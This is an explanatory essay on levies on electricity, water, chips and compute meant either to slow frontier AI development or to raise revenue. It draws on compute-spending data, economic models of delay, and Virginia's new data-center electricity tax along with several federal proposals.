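# Slowing frontier AI development with taxes on energy, water and computing

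## What goes into frontier AI and what a tax on it would touch

An input tax on artificial intelligence is a charge on something AI developers buy or use up, such as electricity, cooling water, chips or computing power. Governments commonly tax electricity for reasons unrelated to AI. The newer idea is to set a charge high enough to delay each new model from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models of their time. Such a charge may be called a tax, a fee or an excise, which is a tax on one particular good or activity, often set per unit, such as per kilowatt-hour. "Levy" covers all of these.

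A tax of this kind would act on pace, meaning how soon anyone develops models above a given level of capability. Pace is different from adoption, which is how quickly firms and households take up existing models, and from the number of new data centers, though the three are easy to confuse. A country could block every new data center, and its developers could still finish the next model on schedule by moving chips from serving customers to research. A charge on each use of a chatbot might keep many offices from adopting it but have little effect on the laboratory's development of new models. The public argument in the United States is mostly about other issues. The bills described in Lightman's *Data center battles started in the states. Now it’s at Congress* are largely about who pays for the power.

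Opinion divides roughly four ways. Some people want to tax the inputs to frontier AI in order to slow its development. Some would tax data centers only to raise money. Others would leave computing untaxed. A fourth group wants the option of a slowdown but thinks energy is the wrong thing to tax, and would have governments limit the computing that developers use for research. The disagreement is partly about values, but a good deal of it is about facts: how much a given tax rate adds to the cost of computing, how much less computing developers then buy, how much this delays new capabilities, and what rivals do in the meantime. If the tax's effect is weak at any of these points, for example because the rate is too small to notice, it raises money but slows development very little.

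### From the power line to the model

A data center gets electricity from the public grid or from generators on the site. The chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which the operator has to remove. The operator can do this by evaporating water, which then has to be replaced with fresh water. Alternatively, the operator can circulate liquid in a closed loop and cool it with fans and chillers, which saves water but usually takes more power. A tax on water alone could therefore push some operators to use more electricity.

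The chips are mostly accelerators, processors built for the huge volume of simple arithmetic that AI requires. The processing they provide is called compute, and people in the field measure it in operations, chip-hours or money. Developers use it in three ways. Much of it goes into experiments and data generation, which include testing ideas at various scales, producing synthetic text for models to learn from, and training models that are never released. Some goes into the final training run, which produces the model that is released. The rest goes into inference, or running the finished model, mostly to answer customers. The first two uses count as R&D compute.

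The freshest figures on the split come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, because it plans to sell shares to the public and had to file a prospectus. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company spent about $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Serving customers took $2.4 billion of that, or at most 27%. Free access to Claude took perhaps another $640 million. At least $5.9 billion, about two thirds, went into training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. (The last two numbers are the outlet's estimates, not lines in the filing.)

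That two thirds includes both final training runs and everything that comes before them. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) is the best source on how it divides between the two. For each of three companies, the paper estimates the computing that went into released models, converts it into dollars at typical rental prices, and divides that by the company's total spending on R&D compute. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in 2024. At two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, they accounted for 22.6% and 12.3%. If Anthropic falls within that range, final runs take between 6% and 15% of all its compute, and experiments and similar work take more than half. This is a guess based on other companies' ratios, but it would be surprising if the order were different.

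OpenAI's full split of compute spending can be roughly estimated for 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, put R&D compute at about $5 billion and inference at $1.8 billion. Combined with the figure for final training runs, this means that about 26% of compute spending went to running models for users, 7% to final training runs and 67% to other research. These estimates are uncertain. They come from documents that investors received in September 2024 and journalists later saw, so the last quarter is a projection. The documents also spread $1 billion of research compute a year over "multiple years" of accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which gives $2 billion, but a different assumption would change the total.

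The split between R&D and inference also changes over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute was about evenly divided between the two by 2025, so R&D had lost share there. R&D gained share at Anthropic, where serving customers had taken up to 44% of compute in the first half of 2025. A levy designed around a fixed ratio would be out of date within a year or so.

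Usable public splits of this kind exist for only two frontier developers, and the division between final runs and other research rests on three companies, two of which spend far less than frontier developers. Denain and Wu say that companies rarely disclose how they allocate compute and that stock-market filings have been their best source. For a tax on electricity, it also matters that their figures are shares of spending. They caution that research tends to keep chips less busy than a final training run does, since experiments fail, wait in queues and need debugging. Idle chips draw less power than working ones, so experiments probably account for a somewhat smaller share of electricity than of spending.

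### The present scale

World data-center electricity use rose 17% in 2025, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects it to double to 1,000 terawatt-hours (1 trillion kilowatt-hours) by 2030. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the expected increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). In the United States, data centers of all kinds used about 4.4% of electricity in 2023, and the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, whose estimate Lightman cites, thought the share could double or triple by 2028.

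The IEA also tracks the construction of 93 large AI-specific sites, partly from satellite images. By September 2026 their inferred capacity had reached 17 gigawatts, ten times that of two years earlier, or an average of about 180 megawatts per site. On completion it should be around 50 gigawatts, or about 540 megawatts per site. Portfolio's *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (2026) reports from the same IEA outlook that all data centers worldwide have a capacity of 120 gigawatts.

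Frontier developers still account for a fairly small share of that total. OpenAI's fleet drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year before. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI together used about three and a half times as much computing power as OpenAI alone. If the other four need about as much electricity per unit of computing as OpenAI does, the five drew a little under 7 gigawatts, or about one-eighteenth of the capacity that the IEA counts. The two counts are most of a year apart, and these fleets grow much faster than data centers in general, so the share must be higher by now. Still, a flat levy on all data-center electricity would take most of its revenue from computing unrelated to frontier models.

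The spending is easier to see. Amazon plans capital expenditure of $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX (which now includes the developer xAI) up to $88 billion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the total at as much as $828 billion. That money buys data centers, chips and other infrastructure, and much of the capacity will go to cloud customers and to the companies' older businesses. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, reports that Anthropic, a developer, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the previous six months combined. It spent $433 million in all of 2023.

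### Where a levy can attach

The tax base is whatever a government charges the levy on. Each point along the chain could serve as a base, and the choice affects who would normally owe the tax and what besides frontier AI would be taxed.

| Levy on | Who would normally owe it | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, per kilowatt-hour | The utility or the data-center operator | All computing in the building, AI or not |
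| Water, by volume | The operator | Mainly sites that cool by evaporation |
| Chips, at sale or import | The seller, importer or buyer | New chips for any use, but none already in place |
| Compute, per chip-hour or per operation | The cloud company or the developer | Whatever uses the statute defines, if somebody keeps the records |
| Tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) | The developer or whoever sells access | Inference, and hardly any research |
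| Revenue | The company that makes the sale | Products already on sale, with no charge on research as such |

Electricity is attractive to tax because it is already metered, but a meter records only kilowatt-hours. It does not show whether the chips were training a new model, answering customers or processing payroll. Knowing who occupies the building would not settle this, because Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to a filing quoted by Tom's Hardware. The problem is worse with Google and Meta, whose parent companies own about a third of the world's AI compute and spread it over frontier models, cloud customers and other internal work. Epoch AI doubts that the frontier laboratories use even half of it. To tax research and spare the rest, an authority would need the operator's or developer's records of which job ran on which chips.

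In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof sorts the possible targets into layers, with infrastructure at the bottom, followed by R&D, training runs and deployment. He objects that halting data-center construction affects deployment as much as training and research, and that it also affects specialized scientific systems such as AlphaFold, which he thinks carry little risk. A charge on a data center's electricity has the same problem because it also applies at the infrastructure layer. A flat charge on tokens falls on use, while the dangers that worry him most (misaligned models and catastrophic misuse) come mainly from models being more capable. He would restrict R&D compute, which developers use to work out the methods behind the next model.

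Some operators who cannot get a grid connection soon enough plan to generate power at the data center itself. In August 2026 companies were planning about 180 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity to supply data centers in the United States, Portfolio reports, more than all the data centers in the world can draw today. Gas turbines are arriving late, so much of that capacity is some way off, and some may never be built. A levy that utilities collect on their sales would miss whatever part of that capacity is at the data centers, unless the statute also covers electricity that a company makes for itself.

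### Who owes the tax and who ends up paying it

The company legally required to pay a tax often does not bear its cost. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, so a tax on data-center electricity would usually fall first on those companies or their utilities. The cloud company may then charge the developer more, and the developer may raise its own prices, so the cost may end up with an employer that buys AI subscriptions for its office workers. Economists' usual rule is that the burden falls on whichever side of a deal finds it harder to walk away or cut back.

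Who bears a new tax also depends on long-term contracts. Anthropic has agreed to pay Google at least $114.5 billion by 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036, and Tom's Hardware notes that it owes both minimums whether or not it uses the capacity. If such a contract lets the cloud company add new taxes to the bill, Anthropic pays them and cannot easily leave. If the contract fixes the price, the cloud company absorbs the taxes until renewal. Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, so it could absorb a modest increase in that cost without raising its prices, although that money also has to cover its research.

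Which of these companies bears the cost of a tax matters a great deal to a government that wants to slow AI development, though it may not matter much to one that only wants revenue. If the landlord absorbs the tax, the developer pays the same price for compute and has the same reasons to buy as much as before. That could change when the landlord decides whether the next data center is worth building.

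## The case for using a tax to slow AI

The idea of slowing AI with a tax reached a wide American audience in spring 2026 under the name "compute tax". In early May the Wall Street Journal published "What Is a 'Compute Tax' and Why Is the Idea Gaining Traction?" (listed in MIT's press coverage as *Simon Johnson is quoted in this Wall Street Journal article*, 2026), and much of the later commentary draws on it. In that report Simon Johnson, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, called the tax "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation", as quoted by the Cato Institute (2026). *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Albrecht, 2026), an essay opposing the tax, omits "to consider" from the quotation, which makes Johnson sound more certain than he was.

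Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia, told the newspaper that only very select circles had discussed the idea half a year earlier, but that it had become much more mainstream within three months (PYMNTS, *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground*, 2026). He described this trend without endorsing the tax. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) advises against taxing compute until machines produce most of the economy's output. But it considers taxes only as a way to raise money, and excludes in a footnote taxes meant to steer behavior or reduce existential risk.

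Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, argued in March that the government should stop taxing labor and tax AI instead, because taxes discourage whatever they fall on and the country should not discourage hiring (Angelo, 2026, *Ex-presidential candidate Andrew Yang says it’s time to ‘stop taxing labor’*). In May he added that any revenue should go directly to ordinary people. Later that month, Casar (2026), a member of Congress, proposed in *Tax AI to Create Jobs* a levy on AI providers based on both tokens and the computing power behind them, with a higher rate for use by big corporations. One of his explicit aims is to slow adoption, which he calls "a feature as much as a bug" because it gives workers more time to adapt.

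All of this is about jobs. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* sorts the tax's supporters into people who want to slow job loss and other disruption, and people who want a new source of revenue for an economy with less human labor. Neither group is mainly asking for the next frontier model to arrive later. Slower automation does have some support in economic theory. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, study temporary taxes on new technologies that give displaced workers time to find other work. (Pascual Restrepo nevertheless opposes a compute tax, which he thinks would also slow uses such as drug discovery.)

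A smaller group wants to slow frontier development, and its members usually favor a different tax. The blogger thezvi, in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, would tax training runs, ideally at a rate that rises faster than model size, computing and data. He thinks the biggest danger comes from training at very large scale, and he wants to push people toward smaller models for everyday work. He treats a tax on using existing models as optional, mainly for people who worry about competition between humans and computers. felipecalerof would tax research computing progressively, below a hard cap.

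### Outside harm as a tax rate

A developer that releases a more capable model collects the revenue, but if criminals use the model to shut down hospitals, or if the developer loses control of it, most of the damage falls on people who had no part in the sale. Economists call such a cost an externality. In 1920 Arthur Pigou argued that a government could correct the problem with a tax. A Pigouvian, or corrective, tax equals the marginal external cost, which is the harm that one more unit of the activity does to others. Faivre and Cen (2026) apply this reasoning to AI in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* and list catastrophic risk among the possible externalities.

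Suppose a developer can buy research computing in $100 million blocks, and each block is worth less to it than the last. Suppose also that each block adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster that would cost other people $3 trillion. The expected harm to others is then $30 million per block.

| Block | Worth to the developer | Cost of the computing | Expected harm to others | Net gain to everyone |
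|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $180 million | $100 million | $30 million | $50 million |
| Second | $150 million | $100 million | $30 million | $20 million |
| Third | $120 million | $100 million | $30 million | −$10 million |
| Fourth | $105 million | $100 million | $30 million | −$25 million |

Without a tax, the developer buys all four blocks. A tax of $30 million per block raises the price to $130 million, so the developer stops after the second block, which is where the total gain is largest.

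These numbers are invented, and the answer depends heavily on the least certain of them, the chance of disaster. If it were one in a million, the correct tax would be $3 million and the developer would still buy four blocks. If it were one in 10,000, the tax would be $300 million and the developer would buy none. Nobody has a reliable way to measure that chance even to within a factor of ten. The example also assumes that outsiders gain nothing from the computing. If they do gain, which Albrecht thinks is plausible, the correct tax would be lower and might even be a subsidy.

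For a tax to slow frontier AI, capability must depend on computing, so that a developer who buys less of it reaches a given level later. The government must also be able to measure what it taxes. IPS Journal's *Why we should tax AI* recommends taxing energy, chips or compute time as the most tangible inputs, though more for fairness and revenue than for delay. Utilities already record electricity and water use, and Faivre and Cen point out that tax authorities already know how to collect and audit, so nobody has to write technical rules for AI systems first. Congress can also pass a tax with a simple majority through budget reconciliation, whereas most other regulation needs a supermajority to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. For somebody who thinks time is short, this may be the most practical reason to choose a tax.

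A levy also takes money that could have paid for the next model. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, a 10% levy would have cost it up to $1 billion in three months if its suppliers had passed on the full amount. Losing that money can slow a developer even if it doesn't respond to the price of each extra chip-hour, but not if investors make up the difference.

A government could instead wait until harm occurs and then make the developer pay for it. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) models a choice between two technologies whose harms are uncertain and favors such after-the-fact tools, especially liability. For ordinary harms, this is a serious alternative to a tax. It works badly for a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and, in the worst case, no one would survive to sue it.

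### Economic models of delay

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, built one of the few economic models that directly address whether to slow a promising technology on purpose. In their economy, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology has a probability *μ* of turning out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster arrives at a rate of *λ* per year, and the damage is proportional to how good the technology has become by then. A sector that has switched has a probability *η* of being unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more optimistic and *μ* falls.

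A planner who cares about everybody lets a sector switch only once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with the technology if a disaster happens. Waiting is worthwhile because the planner learns more before the choice becomes irreversible. In the paper's numerical illustration, *μ* starts at 20%, a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive if there is going to be one, and half of the sectors that have switched cannot go back. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, full adoption takes about 40 years on the best path if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

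A better technology should spread more slowly because faster growth makes the eventual damage larger. It also moves more of the benefit into the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little of it. In the published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) restrict this result to cases where the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity.

Private firms switch too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on use can correct this if it equals

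$$\tau = \mu\lambda\eta\,\frac{\delta-\gamma}{\rho-g_N}\,Q_N,$$

where *δ* is the damage to society and *γ* the part that the firm bears, both per unit of the technology's quality *Q<sub>N</sub>*. The technology grows at the rate *g<sub>N</sub>*, and *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future. Take a sector where a disaster would do damage worth four times its output every year, and where firms would bear half of that. With the paper's starting values and growth of 2.6%, the formula gives a tax of about 71% of the sector's output. With growth of 3.8% it gives 500%, which amounts to a ban.

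Acemoglu and Lensman's model supports a tax that delays the use of a technology. A tax can't slow the technology's development in the model, because the technology improves at a fixed rate whatever anyone does. The model also assumes that people learn about the danger as time passes, and that they learn equally fast however many sectors have switched to the technology. The case for delaying frontier development depends heavily on that assumption. If researchers can study a dangerous capability only in models that have it, they will learn less in a year without such models than the formula implies. The argument for delay applies much better if they can use the year to improve safeguards or to understand existing models.

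The model also weakens the case for a flat tax, such as a levy per kilowatt-hour. Taxing every sector at the same rate produces the best outcome only if firms bear more of the damage in the sectors where society suffers more. Otherwise sectors adopt the technology in the wrong order, and a temporary ban on the most dangerous uses may do better than a tax.

Charles Jones's paper *The AI Dilemma* (2023) examines whether to use AI at all. In his model, as Acemoglu and Lensman summarize it, AI raises economic growth but has a small probability of causing human extinction. The right choice depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer, and on whether there is a ceiling on how much consumption can benefit them. If there is, even enormous growth can justify only a limited risk of extinction. But the model does not include learning over time or a choice of how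 fast to adopt AI. It can support caution for people with certain preferences, but it is not an argument for a delay or a tax.

### A tax on training data

An earlier proposal aimed directly at general AI, meaning systems that can do most of what people can do. Around the time of GPT-4, two entrants in a hackathon on slowing such systems suggested a tax on training data. In its simplest form the tax is

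$$\text{tax} = \gamma \times P \times D,$$

where *P* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), *D* is the amount of new training data in bytes, and *γ* is now a rate that the government sets for each type of data. Small models would be exempt. The entrants chose *γ* so that ChatGPT, which they took to have 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of training text, would owe $1 billion, or about 200 times the cost of the training run. At the same rate, a skin-cancer detector with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of data would owe 73 cents.

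They considered a steeper formula, like the kind thezvi prefers, but leaned toward this one. Splitting the data into smaller batches does not reduce the tax. If someone finds a way to get the same capability from half the parameters, the tax falls by half, whereas under a very steep formula it might fall to almost nothing.

Despite its name, this is close to a tax on training compute. By a common rule of thumb, training a standard model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, so the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens is roughly proportional to the compute used. The exemption would leave many small experiments untaxed.

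One commenter raised an objection that applies to any corrective tax on AI. A thousand motorists do about a thousand times as much harm as one, so it makes sense for a carbon tax to charge each of them for the fuel they burn. With AI, the first company to reach a new level of capability creates most of the added danger, and a company that later trains a similar model adds less. The commenter suggested taxing only models near the frontier, such as those with at least 30% of the leading model's parameters. The commenter thought even that might be the wrong tool, because probably fewer than five companies had a realistic chance of building general AI first, and an international body could simply require them to get permission. Another reader warned that developers could rent hardware in a permissive country or train a large model as separate parts. The entrants doubted that training in parts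 would work for general AI.

### What an electricity or water meter can measure

Metered energy and water use is a good basis for taxing environmental harm, because that harm depends little on what the computing is for. A kilowatt-hour from a gas plant releases about the same amount of carbon whether the chips are training a model or storing photographs, and each gallon of water that a data center evaporates in a dry county reduces the county's supply by a gallon. Metered use is a worse measure of the danger from AI capabilities, which depends on how the computing is used. A kilowatt-hour spent testing a new training method may bring a dangerous model closer, while one spent answering a customer with last year's model hardly does.

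Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on a poor proxy can charge too little for harmful activity and too much for useful activity. A flat electricity tax has both problems, because it charges the same for every kilowatt-hour and falls mostly on computing unrelated to frontier models. Water is an even worse proxy, since an operator can avoid most of the tax by changing its cooling system and still train the same model.

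The aims of protecting the environment and slowing AI can conflict. Faivre and Cen expect taxes on energy and water to encourage more efficient training, which is what an environmental tax should do. But a developer that can train the same model with less electricity can also train a better one with the electricity it has. Gordon and Patel write in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* that more efficient training also shrinks the base of a compute tax.

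Avi-Yonah (2025), in *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?*, proposes basing the tax on measured harm instead of inputs. Indices would track, for example, how many false statements a model produces or how much copyrighted material went into it, and a worse score would mean a higher tax. This deals with the proxy problem for harms that happen often enough to be counted. It is much harder to build an index for a catastrophe that has never happened, although tests of dangerous capabilities might provide a rough score.

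A supporter can accept all these objections and still want to tax electricity. Someone who sees a serious chance of catastrophe may think delay is worth making payroll software more expensive, and a government can start collecting this tax sooner than it can build a system for auditing research. But this defends the tax only as a blunt way to slow AI, and the government can no longer set the rate to match the harm, because no one can say how much danger a kilowatt-hour adds. It would have to decide how much delay it wants and then work out what rate, if any, would produce it.

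## The case for taxing data centers to raise money without slowing them

Most politicians who want to tax data centers expect the construction boom to continue and want to raise public money from it rather than stop it. Their taxes can look almost identical to one meant to slow AI, since both may charge for electricity or computing. But if developers paid the tax and bought just as much computing as before, these politicians would consider it a success, while people who want to slow AI would consider it a failure.

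The leading AI companies now pay little federal tax. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are very profitable, but together they received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. About three quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labor, so if AI replaces many workers, the government will lose revenue just as more people need its help. The government can collect a tax on electricity or sales before a company makes a profit. Such a tax may also be popular. Ramzanali cites an October 2026 poll in which 64% of voters in battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies.

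Ten of the 34 taxes in Ramzanali's catalogue fall on data centers, including taxes on electricity, emissions and gross receipts, and a fee on water. He thinks taxes on AI could make companies pay their fair share, cover the costs data centers impose on their neighbors, discourage layoffs and speculative investment, and limit the companies' power, but he does not list delaying more capable models as an aim.

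Virginia already has such a tax, the *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (Virginia General Assembly, 2026), which it enacted in a few paragraphs of the state budget. In *Why We Need to Tax AI* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren proposes a federal excise on the energy that data centers use. The Democrats on the Senate Finance Committee, led by Ron Wyden, would tax data centers' sales instead. Their staff set out the plan in a white paper, *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, and invited comments on it until the end of August 2026. Casar's levy, also in the table, is the only one of the four whose sponsor openly wants to slow anything, and its target is the adoption of AI rather than its development.

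| Levy | Base and rate | Who owes it | Use of the money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Electricity, at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour | Whoever pays the data center's electric bill or runs its generators | The state's general budget | In force from July 2026 through June 2028 |
| Warren | Data-center energy, no rate given | AI companies, through their data centers | Health care, education, a jobs guarantee, unemployment insurance | Proposed in an opinion article in May 2026 |
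| Senate Finance Democrats | Gross receipts, at a "low single-digit rate" | The data-center operator | Communities and workers, with details still open | White paper, with draft legal text promised for the fall |
| Casar | Tokens and the computing behind them, with a higher rate for big corporations | AI providers | Creating jobs | Proposed in May 2026 |

### Virginia's electricity tax

Virginia is the largest data-center market in the Western Hemisphere, according to Wingfield (2026), in *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*. Its data-center tax came out of a budget fight. The state Senate wanted to end a sales-tax exemption for data-center equipment, while the House of Delegates and Governor Abigail Spanberger wanted to keep it, at least until someone studied the consequences. Andrews (2026), in *Virginia budget with data center tax moves to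 Spanberger's desk*, reports that the dispute threatened to shut down the state government for the first time in its history.

In June, Senate committee staff suggested a fee on data centers' diesel generators as a compromise. The fee would have been $35 to $45 per kilowatt of output, depending on capacity and emission standards, and the staff expected it to raise $582 million in its first fiscal year and $1.2 billion in the next, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse*. Legislators instead chose a tax on electricity, an idea Spanberger had proposed in the spring. On June 22, the Senate passed it 23 to 16 and the House passed it 71 to 22. Spanberger signed the budget on June 30, one day before the tax took effect, according to Williams Mullen's *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026).

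The tax applies to facilities that mainly store, manage and process digital data and have equipment for at least one megawatt of power and cooling. The rate is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. If different companies own, run and occupy a building, the one responsible for the electric bill owes the tax. The utility adds it to the bill as a separate line. An operator that generates its own electricity must report its use and pay the state directly.

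Donnellan (2026) estimates that a data center with a maximum load of 100 megawatts, averaging 90% of that load, would owe about $8.7 million a year in tax. The estimate appears in *Virginia's power tax exposes policy trade-offs*, an analysis for the Uptime Institute, which advises data-center operators. Cutting the load by one megawatt all year would save the operator about $96,000. Donnellan expects complications in buildings with several tenants, where operators may need to review their contracts.

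Virginia's tax on data center electricity applies to an ordinary cloud data center that stores hospital records or runs a retailer's website just as it does to one full of AI accelerators. National Law Review's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption* infers that the legislature was mainly aiming at AI, because the law exempts facilities whose primary purpose is internet access or communication services, but this reads too much into the exemption.

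The law also caps what the state can keep at $600 million a year, which goes into the general budget. The state returns anything above that to the operators in the following fiscal year, in proportion to what each paid, after deducting its administrative costs. If it collected $650 million, for example, an operator that had paid 1% of the total would get back $500,000 of its $6.5 million, before that deduction.

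The cap changes the incentive considerably. Operators have to use about 54.5 terawatt-hours in a year for the tax to raise $600 million, which means an average load of 6.23 gigawatts. Beyond that point, the industry as a whole pays $600 million however much electricity it uses. Ignoring administrative costs, the average tax after refunds is

$$\text{net tax}=\frac{60}{E}\ \text{cents per kilowatt-hour},$$

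where *E* is the industry's total taxed use in terawatt-hours and is at least 54.5. At 80 terawatt-hours the tax falls to 0.75 cents, and at 109 it is 0.55 cents, half the official rate. A small operator still pays roughly this average on each extra kilowatt-hour. An operator with a fifth of the state's data-center load pays a fifth less than the average on its extra use, because that use also noticeably increases the total by which everybody divides the fixed bill. A tax designed to restrain an industry would not normally get lighter as the industry grows.

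It is unclear whether collections will reach the cap in the first year. In mid-October Spanberger announced that the tax had raised $25 million. Officials expected at least $90 million once utilities with older payment systems had handed over the rest, according to WVTF's *Spanberger's new data center energy consumption tax nets $25 million* (2026). October receipts of $66.5 million then brought the total to $91.4 million, as Schmidt reports in *Virginia runs $394 million ahead of revenue forecast through October*. Most of October's money may therefore have been late payments for the summer. If $91.4 million is all the tax owed for July and August, a full year would raise about $550 million, slightly less than the cap. If October was a normal month, a year would raise almost $800 million and the operators would get refunds. The state still projects $600 million by the end of June 2027.

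### Why Virginia's tax is not a brake

According to National Law Review, the refund is hard to reconcile with a wish to discourage data centers. States tax cigarettes and alcohol partly to discourage purchases, but they do not usually refund revenue above a limit. The Virginia tax also expires after two years, which is shorter than the planning period for many data centers.

The legislature also kept the sales-tax exemption. The state estimates from companies' own reports that the exemption was worth about $1.94 billion in fiscal 2025, more than three times what the new tax can raise in a year. Donnellan warns against comparing these figures too directly because the exemption's value depends on how much equipment companies buy that year. Operators reported investing $48.6 billion in Virginia in fiscal 2025, so the most the state can keep from the new tax in a year equals about 1.2% of that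 amount.

Governor Spanberger told Politico, "We want data centers to pay their fair share," according to the Virginia Governor's Office's *Governor Spanberger Highlights First-of-Its-Kind Data Center Energy Consumption Tax in Politico Interview* (2026). In the same interview, she defended the industry as important to Virginia's economy and to American leadership in technology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Spanberger draws a hard line on data center bans* (2026). When a Republican state senator asked her to stop all new data centers, she left the decision to local governments, as The Daily Signal's *Data Center Tax Break Under Fire* reports.

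The industry still objected. Josh Levi, who heads the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, said the tax would raise costs, drive away investment and jobs, and damage Virginia's reputation as a reliable place to do business. Trade groups usually give such warnings, but this one may be partly true. E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* reports that companies had previously protected their tax incentives by threatening to build elsewhere. That threat had weakened because other states were considering restrictions or moratoriums. The first few months of tax receipts can't show whether the tax will drive away investment, because companies decided years ago to build the data centers that are now paying it.

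Environmental groups thought the tax was too weak. Victoria Higgins of the Chesapeake Climate Action Network Action Fund said the budget continued to subsidize some of the world's wealthiest companies and would allow unchecked growth. For water, the budget relies on rules instead of a fee, which would have let operators keep evaporating drinking water if they were willing to pay. The state's environmental agency has until July 2027 to write regulations for areas where cooling water is scarce, and new data centers there will have to use air cooling, closed loops or something more efficient (Cline, Heckt and colleagues, 2026, *Virginia legislators advance $205 billion budget including new tax on data centers*).

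Spanberger calls the tax the first of its kind, which is fair if she means a statewide tax on data centers' energy in the United States, though it is less novel internationally. Sweden and Norway have stopped charging data centers a reduced electricity tax, and Finland planned to move them to the general rate in July 2026. The Nordic changes remove a discount, whereas Virginia created an extra charge for one industry. Virginians were already paying a general tax on electricity consumption, which has existed for about 25 years, according to *Data Centers Will Pay Same Tax on Solar Power as on Coal*, a post on the blog Bacon's Rebellion.

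### The federal proposals

Warren wants "a reasonable excise tax on the energy used by data centers" and promises that America would stay competitive in AI. She would focus the tax on companies that can afford it, with larger data centers paying more. She doesn't say whether they would pay more only because they use more electricity, as under a flat tax per kilowatt-hour, or would also pay a higher rate on each kilowatt-hour. A graduated rate would weigh more heavily on the enormous sites where developers train frontier models. Warren also calls for regulation of AI's worst harms, such as cyberattacks, but treats it as separate from taxation.

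The Senate Finance staff are even more explicit that they do not want a slowdown. They write that their proposals "will not end data center development" and that the construction boom could last for many more years. They would start by removing tax advantages they consider wasteful because companies would build the data centers anyway. New data centers would lose investment from opportunity zone funds, which get tax benefits for investing in poor areas. Real estate investment trusts, companies that own property and receive favorable tax treatment, would lose that treatment on rent from new data centers. Companies could no longer use 100% bonus depreciation for the equipment inside these data centers.

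Bonus depreciation is probably the most important of these for AI chips. It lets a company deduct the whole cost of equipment from its taxable profit in the year of purchase, instead of over several years. If a profitable cloud company buys $10 billion of chips, the deduction immediately saves it $2.1 billion in tax at the federal rate of 21%. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years, beginning in the year of purchase, would save it $420 million a year. The total is the same, but the later savings are worth less. At a discount rate of 8% a year, the spread-out deduction is worth about $1.81 billion today, so losing the bonus costs the company about $290 million, or 2.9% of the price of the chips. A company with no taxable profit loses much less, because it has no tax bill for the deduction to reduce.

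The staff would then add an excise on each operator's gross receipts, its total sales before expenses. The operator is usually the company that runs the data center and can sell its services. At an illustrative rate of 2%, a data center with $1 billion in annual sales would owe $20 million, even if it lost money. The base is much broader than Virginia's because it includes what customers pay for the chips as well as for electricity. A 100-megawatt site would owe $8.7 million in Virginia, and the 2% tax would exceed that once the site's annual sales passed about $435 million.

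The staff would exempt internet infrastructure, small corporate computing departments, and small local operators that don't sell to the largest cloud companies. They also want to tax older facilities less, since they date the present boom from the end of 2023. If a fifth of a data center's assets, measured by original cost, were in service before 2024, its tax would fall by 20%. The very largest companies would not get this reduction. They would also face a minimum tax base calculated from their costs, so that they could not avoid the tax by using their own data centers without recording a sale.

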